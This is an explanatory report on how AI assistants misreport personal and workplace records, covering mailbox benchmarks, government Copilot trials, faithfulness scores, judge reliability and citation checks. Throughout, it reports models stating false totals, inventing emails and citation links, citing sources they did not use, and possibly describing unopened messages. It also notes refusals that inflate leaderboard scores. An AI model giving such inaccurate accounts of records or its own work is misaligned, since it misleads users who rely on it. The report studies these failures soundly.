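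Claude Opus 4.5 ranked only tenth of the 13 models at recognising conflicts between documents, with a score of 26.9%. This suggests that noticing a conflict is a partly separate skill from noticing that an answer is missing.

Some of the test questions came with instructions for handling sources, such as citing both reports if they conflict. All 13 models recognised more conflicts when they had such instructions, but only two were significantly better at declining to answer. A likely reason is that both conflicting figures appear in the sources, whereas to detect a gap the model has to judge whether related material is enough to answer the question. Explicit permission to abstain might therefore have prevented fewer of the confident wrong answers in Chen and colleagues' mailbox tests than one would hope. The evidence is indirect, though, because Miao and colleagues did not add the instructions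 at random, and the questions with instructions were different from those without.

In the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model met 83.8% of individual requirements, including rules on format and tone, but met every requirement in only 26.8% of its answers. Much of that gap may arise because each answer has to meet several requirements at once. A model that meets each of seven independent requirements 83.8% of the time will meet all seven about 29% of the time, or about 24% with eight requirements. The 26.8% also does not measure truthfulness, because an accurate answer in the wrong format fails.

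Missing answers and conflicts were rare in the original logs, so the researchers created extra cases. The results show how models respond to these problems but don't measure how often employees meet them. A language model did much of the grading, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 150. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### EmailBench: completing office tasks

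Workplace assistants often have to act on what they read. *EmailBench*, which Microsoft researchers described in September 2026, contains 206 office tasks, such as finding a time when everyone in an email thread is free and creating the meeting. The agents work in a simulated mailbox with 65 messages and 15 calendar events. Programs check the outcome or look for particular text in the answer, and a language model grades most tasks against written criteria.

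The researchers tested eight model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5 did worst, passing 20.9%. Sonnet failed most of the tasks even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without an error. A search can run without an error and still return the wrong messages or only the start of a thread, as happened when the Claude agent missed the reply in message 28.

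The table shows the percentage of tasks passed in some of the categories.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | 39 | 35.9 | 38.5 | 23.1 |
| Reading calendars | 12 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Writing messages | 15 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Changing calendars | 12 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Organising folders | 9 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 44.4 |

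Sonnet's 8.3% for reading calendars is one pass in 12 tasks, so two more passes would have put it level with GPT-5.4.

Most of the tasks test whether the agent did the work, not only whether its statements were true. Only 51 of the 206 are in the two reading categories. In one of the others, Sonnet had to sort an inbox in a set order. It made 29 tool calls, created the same three folders twice, and was still announcing that it would fetch more messages when it reached the limit of 15 rounds. Failing to finish a job is different from misreporting an email, so the overall failure rate of 66.5% can't be read as a rate of false statements.

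The pass rates are also uncertain. The researchers identified 54 tasks that needed a tool the agents lacked or named a user whose mailbox was not in the simulation. Removing these tasks lowered the scores of all eight configurations, when it should have raised them. Sonnet passed 48.1% of the 54 problem tasks but only 28.3% of the other 152. An agent should rarely be able to complete a task without the right tool or mailbox, so the grading was probably too lenient on some of these tasks. A language model was the only grader for 42.6% of the problem tasks, compared with 13.2% of the others.

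Other faults could make the agents look worse than they were. Some checks required exact text that a correct answer might not contain. The simulation also dropped fractions of an hour when it built the calendar, so an agent could accurately report the meeting length it saw and still not match the expected answer. And after moving messages, an agent could still see the mailbox as it was before, which might lead it to repeat the work.

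Each configuration attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much its score would vary between runs. A real mailbox would also need much more searching than one with 65 messages.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks without making any tool calls. In some of those replies, the model may have honestly said that it could not do the task. In others, it may have described messages it had never opened, which would be input hallucinations. The published results don't separate the two.

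### What staff noticed in Copilot trials

Governments have asked staff about errors they encountered while using AI assistants at work. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a UK pilot with 1,000 licences that ran from October to December 2024. In November, the department asked licence holders to fill in a diary, and it analysed 300 of the diaries. The diary included the question "have you encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact?"

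Of the 300 people, 66 (22%) said they had noticed a false or misleading statement and 128 (43%) said they had not. Another 32 were unsure, 65 did not answer and nine had not used Copilot. Of those who answered yes or no, 34% said yes.

Two larger UK trials asked about accuracy in other ways.

| Trial | Licences | Survey responses | What staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 diaries | 22% had noticed false or misleading information |
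| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 1,716 | 85% rated the accuracy of meeting notes as good or very good |
| Twelve government organisations | 20,000 | 7,115 | Some raised concerns about incorrect information, but the report gives no percentage |

The three trials are not independent samples, because both departments also took part in the cross-government trial. The evidence is also old, as all three trials began in autumn 2024 and Copilot's models have changed since then.

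The Australian trial's results were less favourable. Most people in its focus groups had encountered inaccurate or invented information, usually in believable statements, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. That doesn't mean Copilot was less accurate in Australia, because one person's example in a focus group can remind others of their own, while someone filling in a diary can skip the question. The Australian participants also said that Copilot's search often returned outdated or irrelevant documents and couldn't prioritise documents from their own team. An employee looking for the office budget could easily get the March figure from such a search.

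IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports that staff at Australia's Treasury worried that Copilot attributed statements in documents to the wrong source, which led to incorrect summaries. This resembles a reading error from the mailbox tests, in which a model attached a true statement to the wrong person.

### Why 22% is not an error rate

The British figure of 22% is the share of people who noticed any false statements, so someone who noticed one in 200 answers counts the same as someone who noticed 50. The question also covered every use of Copilot, including requests for public facts, so some of the false statements may not have involved the department's records.

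The 22% figure is a poor guide to how often individual answers were wrong, as a rough calculation shows. Licence holders used Copilot an average of 72 times over the whole pilot, so perhaps 40 times by the week of the diary. If every use carried the same risk, about one use in 160 would have to produce a noticed error for 22% of people to notice at least one. The true error rate would then be about one in 80 if users noticed half of all errors, or one in 16 if they noticed a tenth. These rates are only illustrative, because some people used Copilot more than others and many uses, such as correcting grammar, involve no question about a record.

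People notice errors more easily in material they already know. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions often trusted Copilot's summaries because they knew the material and could see that the summaries matched it. But staff especially valued summaries when catching up after an absence, and someone who missed a meeting can't check the notes against memory. The 85% rating for meeting notes may therefore be more reliable for meetings people attended than for those they missed.

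Staff also checked answers unevenly. Some at the Department for Business and Trade said they might not check an answer thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. In the cross-government trial, custom Copilot agents that drew on a OneDrive folder struggled to identify which documents they had used, which would make their answers harder to verify. Managers can't be relied on to catch the remaining errors either. In Australia, only about 36% were confident they could tell Copilot's work from work done without it.

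The Department for Business and Trade also ran a small test that did not depend on users noticing mistakes. It gave 11 people set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it. Summaries of reports averaged 4 for accuracy with Copilot and 2.5 without. For data analysis in Excel, the averages were 1.5 with Copilot and 2.7 without, and the people with Copilot took about four and a half minutes longer. Only two or three people did each task under each condition, so differences in skill could explain the results. Still, users who kept diaries had reported that Copilot saved them an average of 0.6 hours per data analysis task, which is a reason to be cautious about their impressions.

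An organisation could measure the error rate by checking a random sample of answers about its records, whether or not users had complained about them. If 20 of 400 were wrong, the rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The checkers would need wider access than the employees who asked the questions, because a checker who couldn't open the finance team's spreadsheet would mark the wrong figure of £35,000 as correct.

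## Faithfulness scores and what they miss

Checking 400 answers by hand takes time, so developers often use software that compares each answer with the retrieved text the model received and gives it a faithfulness score. This comparison doesn't require the correct answers, so the software can score thousands of answers, but it can also give a wrong answer a perfect score.

### How to calculate the score

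First, a language model splits the answer into separate claims. Next, a judge, usually another model, compares each claim with the supplied text. This comparison is called an *entailment check*. The software then divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose an assistant receives all four dentist entries, lists them correctly and then adds them up to $295 instead of $285. The records support four of the answer's five claims, so it scores 0.8. A reply of only "$295" would score 0. Listing the entries correctly raises the score even though the user gets the same wrong total.

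The judge also needs a rule for claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Under a strict rule, a claim counts only if the text supports it. Under a lenient rule, it counts unless the text contradicts it. If *s* claims are supported, *c* are contradicted and *n* are neither, the two scores are:

strict = *s* ÷ (*s* + *c* + *n*)

lenient = (*s* + *n*) ÷ (*s* + *c* + *n*)

The lenient rule is risky for private records because an invented record often doesn't contradict the real ones. If an assistant adds a $60 X-ray in March to the dentist's bill, the four real entries neither support nor contradict the claim. Bard's invented email would probably pass too, since a newsletter about Elon Musk has no information on whether Kevin Roose was afraid of failing.

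### From RAGAS to the current leaderboards

RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for RAG systems presented in 2024, uses the strict version. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026), a language model checks each claim, and RAGAS reports the fraction that the retrieved text supports.

RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses from six models, uses human annotators instead. They marked the exact words that the source did not justify, separating those that conflicted with the source from those that had no basis in it. A lenient score would miss the second group. Shen counted 1,706 of 5,767 question-answering responses (29.6%) with at least one marked passage. The rate ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the small model Llama-2-7B.

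Counting whole answers this way is stricter than counting claims. If each claim has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has only a 74% chance of being fully supported. Two developers could therefore report 97% and 74% for the same model because they used different counting methods.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that scores whole answers. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 act as judges. An answer fails if a judge finds even one unsupported claim that needed support. It also fails if it is too vague to address the request, so a model can't earn a high score by saying very little. The final score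 is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

When the new version launched in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) came next. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, well below the older GPT-5. These models were all at least a year old by December 2026, so the ranking is a poor guide to current assistants.

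Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a separate leaderboard that tests only summaries. Its current version, launched in late 2025, has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. A trained classifier called HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

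The two leaderboards treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of the hallucination rate and publishes a separate answer rate. Suppose a model that answers every request gets 100 of 1,000 summaries wrong, including 40 of the hardest 50. If it refused those 50, its hallucination rate would fall from 10% to 6.3% (60 of 950). Its answer rate would be 95%, just enough to appear in Vectara's chart of the 25 best models. If FACTS Grounding counted those refusals as failures to address the request, the model's failure rate would rise from 10% to 11% (110 of 1,000).

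On both leaderboards, the model receives the document it needs and doesn't have to search someone's records, so an answer that is faithful to the document will usually be correct. The people who wrote the FACTS prompts were also told to avoid mathematical reasoning, so the benchmark, like EnronQA, is a weak test of whether a model reports totals correctly.

### A perfect score for the wrong total

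When the assistant has to find the records itself, a faithful answer can easily be wrong. Suppose the search misses the $85 payment and the assistant replies, "You paid $200: $120 in February and $120 in June, less a $40 refund in November." The user actually paid $285, but the answer scores 1.0 under either rule because the retrieved entries support all four claims.

Even a judge with the full records would find only one false claim and lower the score to 0.75, although that claim is the total, the only thing the user asked for.

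Improving the search could even lower the faithfulness score. With the October payment included, the model has one more amount to copy and add, which gives it another chance to make a mistake. A developer who relied only on this score might reject a change that made the totals more accurate.

A false absence can also get a perfect score. Suppose a search for "dentist" wrongly returns nothing and the assistant replies, "You made no payments to a dentist this year." Under the lenient rule, this scores 1.0 because an empty result contains nothing to contradict it. Under the strict rule, one judge might accept the empty result as support, while a more careful one would score the answer 0.

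The lenient rule would also give full marks to the Claude agent that missed the reply in message 28. An agent that admitted it had seen only part of the thread would get the same score, so the rule can't distinguish a false claim of absence from an honest abstention.

### Higher scores without any documents

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching 40,181 passages from medical research. They put the same 250 questions to each system, and GPT-4o-mini wrote each answer from the ten passages that the search returned. They also ran the questions with no passages.

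The answers written without passages had the highest average faithfulness score, 0.978. Answers from the five search methods averaged between 0.893 and 0.902. Each average covers 250 answers, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Bal and Puhan explain that their scoring software, DeepEval, looks for claims that contradict the supplied text, so when no text was supplied, there was nothing to contradict. Elsewhere they define faithfulness by the strict rule, under which every claim needs support. By that definition, any answer that made medical claims without a source should have scored 0. An answer with no claims would have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

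A second DeepEval measure, which rates how directly an answer addresses the question, showed a problem. Answers without passages averaged 0.287, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for the others. But some of those low ratings may have gone to answers that followed the prompt correctly. Bal and Puhan's standard prompt told the model to report insufficient evidence if the documents did not contain the answer, and doing so would get a high score for faithfulness and probably a low one for addressing the question.

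One search method, designed to return a varied set of passages, scored 0.775 for contextual recall, a measure of how much of the necessary information the passages contained. Plain embedding search scored 0.887. Yet the two methods' faithfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.893 and 0.897. Bal and Puhan credit the prompt with keeping the model faithful even when the search was worse. That may be right, but the result also shows that a developer could lose a substantial amount of the evidence without any visible change in the faithfulness score.

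### A perfect score on 20 questions

Orbit AI is a question-answering system for workplace records. In *ORBITAI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) tested it on an invented company with three documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages. They wrote 100 questions, 20 of which could not be answered from the records. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with different records available.

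| Records available | Correctness (100 questions) | Faithfulness | Questions scored for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 1.00 | 20 |
| Documents only | 53.0% | 0.835 | 100 |
| Documents, tasks and chat | 74.5% | 0.900 | 100 |

The highest score, 1.00, covers only the 20 unanswerable questions. Gupta and colleagues left out the other 80 answers because, without records, there was no evidence to compare them with. They warn against comparing the 1.00 with the other two scores.

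Gemini correctly declined to answer each of the 20 unanswerable questions. Those refusals accounted for 20 of the 22.5 points in its correctness score. It earned only 2.5 points on the 80 answerable questions.

A fair comparison would use the same questions in every row. Gemini got full marks for correctness on the 20 unanswerable questions in all three set-ups, so having no records gave it no advantage there. If those answers were also fully faithful each time, its faithfulness on the remaining 80 questions was about 0.79 with documents only and 0.88 with all the records.

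A small, unusual subset can also make a model look worse than it is. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, scored only 0.10 on the same 20 questions without records. Gupta and colleagues scored the answers by searching for set words and phrases, and they acknowledge that this missed some refusals. They describe two of these among the 20 answers. Counting them would double Llama's score to 0.20, and there may have been others.

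The documents-only results show how far faithfulness and correctness can diverge when both cover all 100 questions. One question needed a release date from a document and a deadline from the task list. Gemini found the date but had no access to the deadline, so it earned half a point for correctness. Such an answer can still be faithful to everything the model received. Some of the remaining gap arises because about ten questions concerned items no longer in the workspace. A model that said it could not find those items would be faithful but lose the correctness point.

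Access to more records also led Llama to report that an existing task was missing. With documents only, it correctly named Priya as the person responsible for a document-export feature. With all the records available, it looked up the task list and reported that the export task did not exist, although it was there under Priya's name. Gupta and colleagues don't establish whether the lookup failed to return the task or Llama overlooked it. A faithfulness score could help distinguish these cases, but only if the judge had the exact output of the lookup.

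### How reliable are the judges?

Cheng and colleagues tested their FACTS judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, and reported a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100 for each judge. This measure gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers, so a judge can't do well just by approving nearly everything.

We can calculate the number of mistakes from their other published figures. People rated 252 of the answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded.

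| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Passing every answer | 0 | 0 | 78.8% |

Simple agreement with people is a poor way to choose a judge. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than Gemini or GPT-5 did, while catching no ungrounded answers. Neither model was very reliable. Gemini caught about half of the ungrounded answers and GPT-5 about two-thirds, but people disagreed with GPT-5 on 60% of the answers it failed.

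The judges' errors also affect the leaderboard scores. On this sample, Gemini passed 77% of the answers and GPT-5 passed 64%, an average of 70%, while human raters passed 79%. A model with a FACTS score of 70% might have scored higher with human raters. Small gaps between models deserve little weight, because the judges' errors may not affect every model equally.

Self-preference could make a judge's mistakes uneven. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that models rate their own output too favourably, and they use two judges to reduce the effect. Both judges come from companies with models in the top four, and the new version dropped a Claude judge that the original had used. This may have helped the Gemini and GPT models slightly, but this bias can't explain the whole ranking, since GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's o3 finished well below Claude 4.5 Opus. Bal and Puhan's results were less protected from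 the bias because GPT-4o-mini judged only its own answers.

Language-model judges can look much better on artificial errors. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge and reported an AUROC of 0.940 to 0.948. AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random faithful answer above a random unfaithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The FACTS judges' yes-or-no verdicts give an AUROC of only about 0.66 for Gemini and 0.70 for GPT-5, though graded scores might have raised those figures a little.

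GPT-4o was tested on easier cases. Yu and colleagues created the unfaithful ones by replacing the evidence with text that contradicted the answer, whereas real mistakes are often subtler. They gave their own detector, which uses a model's internal activity, a harder test that also included cases where the evidence supported only part of the answer. On Llama 3's answers to a set of multi-step questions, the detector scored 0.993 on contradictions but 0.855 on partial support.

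The choice of judge also affects speed and privacy. GPT-4o took about five seconds per answer, which is a long wait for someone who wants a bank balance, and using it as an outside judge means sending the user's records to another company. The internal detector took less than a thousandth of a second, but it needs access to the inside of the model, so a developer building on another company's closed model could not use it.

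Trained classifiers such as HHEM are another option and can be cheaper to run than a large language model. Vectara's launch post doesn't report how often HHEM agrees with people, so the leaderboard alone can't show how many of its hallucination verdicts are right. Vectara also sells HHEM, which gives the company an interest in presenting it as reliable.

Shen tested a simpler classifier on RAGTruth. It measured how similar an answer's sentences were to the retrieved passages, on the assumption that unsupported sentences would be less similar. Its overall AUROC was 0.556, barely better than guessing. GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher on average than its sound ones. One unsupported GPT-4 answer, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, got the highest possible score because its wording was so close to the passages.

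The reversal for GPT-4 is weak evidence, because the test set had only 146 of its answers and probably about six contained hallucinations. The underlying problem is still plausible for personal records, because a measure of similar wording could easily treat "You paid $58 in October" as support for "You paid $85 in October".

Researchers usually test automatic judges against human ratings, but those aren't perfect either. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed when rating the same answer, so some of the errors in the table may be the human raters' mistakes. Raters who see only the retrieved text would also give the $200 dental answer a perfect score.

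### What to measure alongside faithfulness

*Retrieval recall* is the share of the necessary records that reached the model. In the $200 example it is three out of four, or 0.75, which suggests that the error came from the search.

An average recall score can be misleading when questions ask for totals. Suppose 100 questions each require adding up four records, and the average recall is 0.75. The search might have found three of the four records every time, in which case the model probably got none of the totals right. Or it might have found all four records for 75 questions and none for the other 25, in which case up to 75 totals could be right. A test of totals should also report how often the search found every record it needed.

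Measuring *correctness* requires comparing the answer with the full records. When the answer is a total, the judge should score only the figure, not the accurate details around it. The $200 answer then scores 0, even if it describes the two payments and the refund correctly.

Measuring recall and correctness requires knowing the right records and answers in advance. A company can do this with invented accounts, but usually not with millions of real mailboxes. A low faithfulness score is still a useful warning there, because a model can rarely guess a private fact, so an unfaithful answer is very likely to be wrong.

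The third measure is *abstention* on questions that the records can't answer. Like Anthropic's missing-file test, it needs to be paired with a score on answerable questions. In the Orbit AI test, Gemini's abstention score was perfect both with no records and with all of them, but its score on the 80 answerable questions was 3% without records and 68% with them.

An abstention test for personal records should also vary how easily the model can tell that data is missing. Researchers could remove the October payment from the dentist's bill and, in half of the tests, show the model that one card had not updated since September. A confident answer of $200 would count as a failure to abstain only in the tests that included this warning.

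## Checking citations and figures against the records

A faithfulness score describes a whole answer, so a low score doesn't show the user which claim is wrong. A citation links one claim to particular records, so software can check that claim separately. It can check whether the cited record exists, contains the quoted words and supports the claim, and whether recalculating a figure gives the same result.

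The table below applies these checks to five mistakes. Four concern the dentist's bill, for which the correct total is $285. The fifth is a genuine quotation credited to the wrong person. In this invented example, Ben, an architect, forwards a message in which Ana, a builder, wrote "I can start on 3 June". The user asks what Ben has agreed to, and the assistant answers that Ben wrote those words and links to his email.

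| Mistake | Record exists | Quoted words appear | Record supports claim | Figure recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $60 X-ray, with a link to a transaction that doesn't exist | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The October payment given as $58 instead of $85 | Missed | Caught | Usually caught | Caught |
| All four entries listed correctly but added up to $295 | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Caught |
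| Ana's words credited to Ben | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Doesn't apply |
| A total of $200 that leaves out the October payment | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Does the cited record exist?

The existence check compares each citation with the list of records that the search returned. It needs no language model and takes a fraction of a second. It catches invented records and links, but it passes any claim, even a false one, that links to a real record. Bard, for example, linked to a real record when it attributed an invented email to Kevin Roose.

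Invented links can be common without this check. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot at Bloomberg in which 55 employees asked an assistant that searched internal documents about 4,000 questions. Some answers had plausible links to pages that the search had not returned. The researchers then gave about 500 of the questions to two open-weight models and told them to cite sources. Llama 3.3 70B included at least one such link in 18% of its answers, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 31%. When the instructions required a citation after every sentence, the rates rose to 23% and 54%, probably because each extra citation was another chance to invent a link.

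A cited source may be real and still not support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. For every subject except programming, a judge model looked up the cited sources, read their full text where it could, and recorded separately whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim.

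In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited a real paper about SimpleQA as support. According to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error.

The next table shows how often each kind of failure occurred on the research questions, as a percentage of claims.

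| Model | Source missing or misidentified | Content not supported by source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same model with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same model with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Web search removed most of the bad references. Even with it, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims and at least 22% of Claude's cited a real source that did not support them. These minimums assume that every bad reference was also counted as unsupported content.

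These models were about a year old by December 2026, and details from research papers are harder to report than those on dental receipts, so the rates are a poor guide to how personal assistants perform. But one cause of the errors probably applies to them too. Fan and colleagues explain that the models often could not open the PDF files behind the links they found. An assistant that can see an email but not its attachment has the same problem.

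### Do the quoted words appear in it?

A program checks a quotation by searching the cited record for the quoted words. This would have caught Bard's invented sentence. A strict search also rejects quotations with harmless differences, such as a line break in the middle of a sentence, so developers often accept a close match.

Kabra and colleagues built their EvidenT system around a check of this kind. A language model first copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and names the source of each. A program then splits each passage into overlapping five-word sequences and calculates what share of them appear in that source. If more than 70% match, the program keeps the whole passage. If the share is lower but above zero, it keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the citation or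 deletes the passage. The language model writes an answer from the passages that remain.

On the Bloomberg questions, the program found that the larger model cited the wrong document for 13.5% of the passages it copied, and the smaller model for 24.2%. For both models, the program could find the right document and correct the citation. No final answer cited a page that the search had not returned. The share of answers citing at least one document that in-house experts considered sufficient rose from 73% to 93% for the larger model and from 52% to 77% for the smaller one.

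The whole process took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 seconds for ordinary prompting. Kabra and colleagues said that using a separate entailment model takes two to three times the usual processing time, which they considered too slow for live use.

These results don't show how many answers were correct. An answer can cite a suitable document and still misreport it, and in EvidenT the model writes the final answer after the program has checked the passages.

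The 70% threshold can also let a wrong figure through. A 40-word passage has 36 five-word sequences. If the model changes one amount in the middle, only five of them break, so 86% still match and the wrong amount stays in. One changed word can get through in any passage of 21 words or more. A close match may be good enough for ordinary prose, but the program should require an exact match for amounts, dates and account numbers.

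Even an exact match doesn't catch the mistake with Ana's message, because her words do appear in Ben's email. Comparing the answer with the email's "From" line would seem to confirm the mistake, since that line names Ben. To catch it, software has to separate forwarded text from what the sender wrote. Replies that include earlier messages cause the same problem.

The quotation check also has little text to match when an assistant paraphrases or calculates. Kabra and colleagues designed EvidenT for answers that stay close to the source's wording. A correct dental total of $285, for example, might not appear in any record.

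### Does the record support the claim?

An entailment check can handle paraphrases. For citations, the software compares each claim only with the records cited for it, so it can also catch a true claim that cites the wrong record.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an early benchmark for automatically scoring citations, and popularised two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited passages together fully support. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation fails if its statement is unsupported, or if the cited passage can't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations are enough without it.

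Suppose an assistant misses the $85 payment in October and writes the following answer.

| Statement | Cited records | Supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| You paid $120 in February | February payment | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You paid $120 in June | June payment, appointment reminder | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| You received a $40 refund in November | None | No | None given |
| You paid $200 in total | February payment, June payment, refund | Yes | 3 of 3 |

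Three of the four statements have enough support, so citation recall is 75%. Five of the six citations are relevant, so precision is 83%. The appointment reminder is the irrelevant one, because the June payment is enough support on its own. All three citations for the total are relevant because the sum needs each of them. If the assistant removed the reminder and cited the refund, both scores would rise to 100%, but the total would still be $85 too low.

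ALCE's results show that citations can improve without the answers becoming more correct. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6%. Gao and colleagues then generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. Average citation recall rose to 84.8%, while correctness stayed at about 40%.

Checking every claim can take a lot of computing. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. The paper introduced a small model that can check a whole sentence at once. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten existing datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost. A company could probably run a model of that size itself, without sending a user's records to an outside service.

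One of the paper's examples resembles the mix-up between Ana and Ben. In an interview, one speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are beyond their control. A second speaker accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. In the summary, experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the error, the checker has to work out who said what and treat the two excuses separately.

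*MiniCheck* assumes that one document is enough to support each claim. This works for many summaries but not for totals. If a dental bill of $285 was paid in four payments, no single entry supports the total, so the software would need to join the four entries before running the check, as ALCE does with the passages cited for a statement.

It is also harder for people to check whether a source supports a claim than whether it exists. Two postgraduates working for Fan and colleagues spent around ten hours on just over 120 claims about research papers, because they had to understand the papers first. The automatic judge's verdicts matched their final labels 97.0% of the time on whether a source was real and correctly identified, but only 87.9% on whether it supported the claim.

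### Removing unsupported statements

Developers can also run the entailment check before the user sees an answer. In Qian, Fan and colleagues' *VeriCite* (2025), a language model drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment model called TRUE removes any statement that its cited passages don't support. The language model then examines the retrieved passages one at a time and drafts a short answer from each useful one. TRUE filters these drafts too. Finally, the language model combines the remaining statements and keeps their citations.

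Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite with five open-weight models on 2,948 questions from four datasets. They reported citation F1, which combines precision and recall and falls sharply if either is low. Compared with plain instructions to cite, VeriCite raised the average score by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 48.2 to 59.0. Average correctness changed by less than one point for every model.

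A further test compared results with and without the entailment check. On the ambiguous factual questions also used in ALCE, Llama 3 8B had a citation F1 of 77.7 with the check and 68.9 without it. The check therefore helped the system give answers that its sources supported, but correctness was 41.6% either way.

Some of VeriCite's gain in citation quality may come from the scoring. VeriCite and ALCE's citation measures both use TRUE, so if TRUE wrongly accepts a statement during writing, it may make the same mistake during scoring. An independent checker, or a sample checked by people, would give a better estimate of the improvement.

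### Citations attached afterwards

A record can support a claim even if the model did not use it. Some systems write the answer first and then look for something to cite. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT answered from memory and software attached the closest passage to each statement. Its correctness score was 38.3%, close to the 40.4% it scored when given passages, but its citation recall was only 26.7%.

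A model can do much the same thing when it has the passages from the start. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model already has an answer and cites a passage that seems to agree with it. They tested for it by copying a few words from a model's answer into a passage the model had retrieved but not cited. Among the new answers that repeated the original statement, 57% now cited the altered passage for it.

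Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and compared the results with a control in which they added no words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still available.

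The added words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Without the added words, the model did not cite those passages for the same claims. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly better at citing the passage it had used.

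*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggests why a few words can have this effect. It examined the internal workings of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the model's citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names. These cues would be a poor way to choose the right message in a long email thread, where nearly every message may contain the same names.

These experiments show that citations can move, but not whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this by changing a fact, such as a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new year and relied on its training if it gave the original one.

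Across six open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about as often as to the rest, so a user could not have told the two groups apart by looking for a citation.

Four entailment models also did no better than chance at separating remembered answers from answers taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it has written. This explains the result well for ordinary passages, where memory and source often agree. It doesn't fully explain their experiment, because the altered passages no longer contained the original year, so a reliable entailment check should have rejected the remembered answers as unsupported. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the main checker instead scored the remembered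 answers slightly higher on average than those taken from the passages. A checker that misses a changed year might also accept $58 in place of $85, which is why the first table lists that error as only "usually caught".

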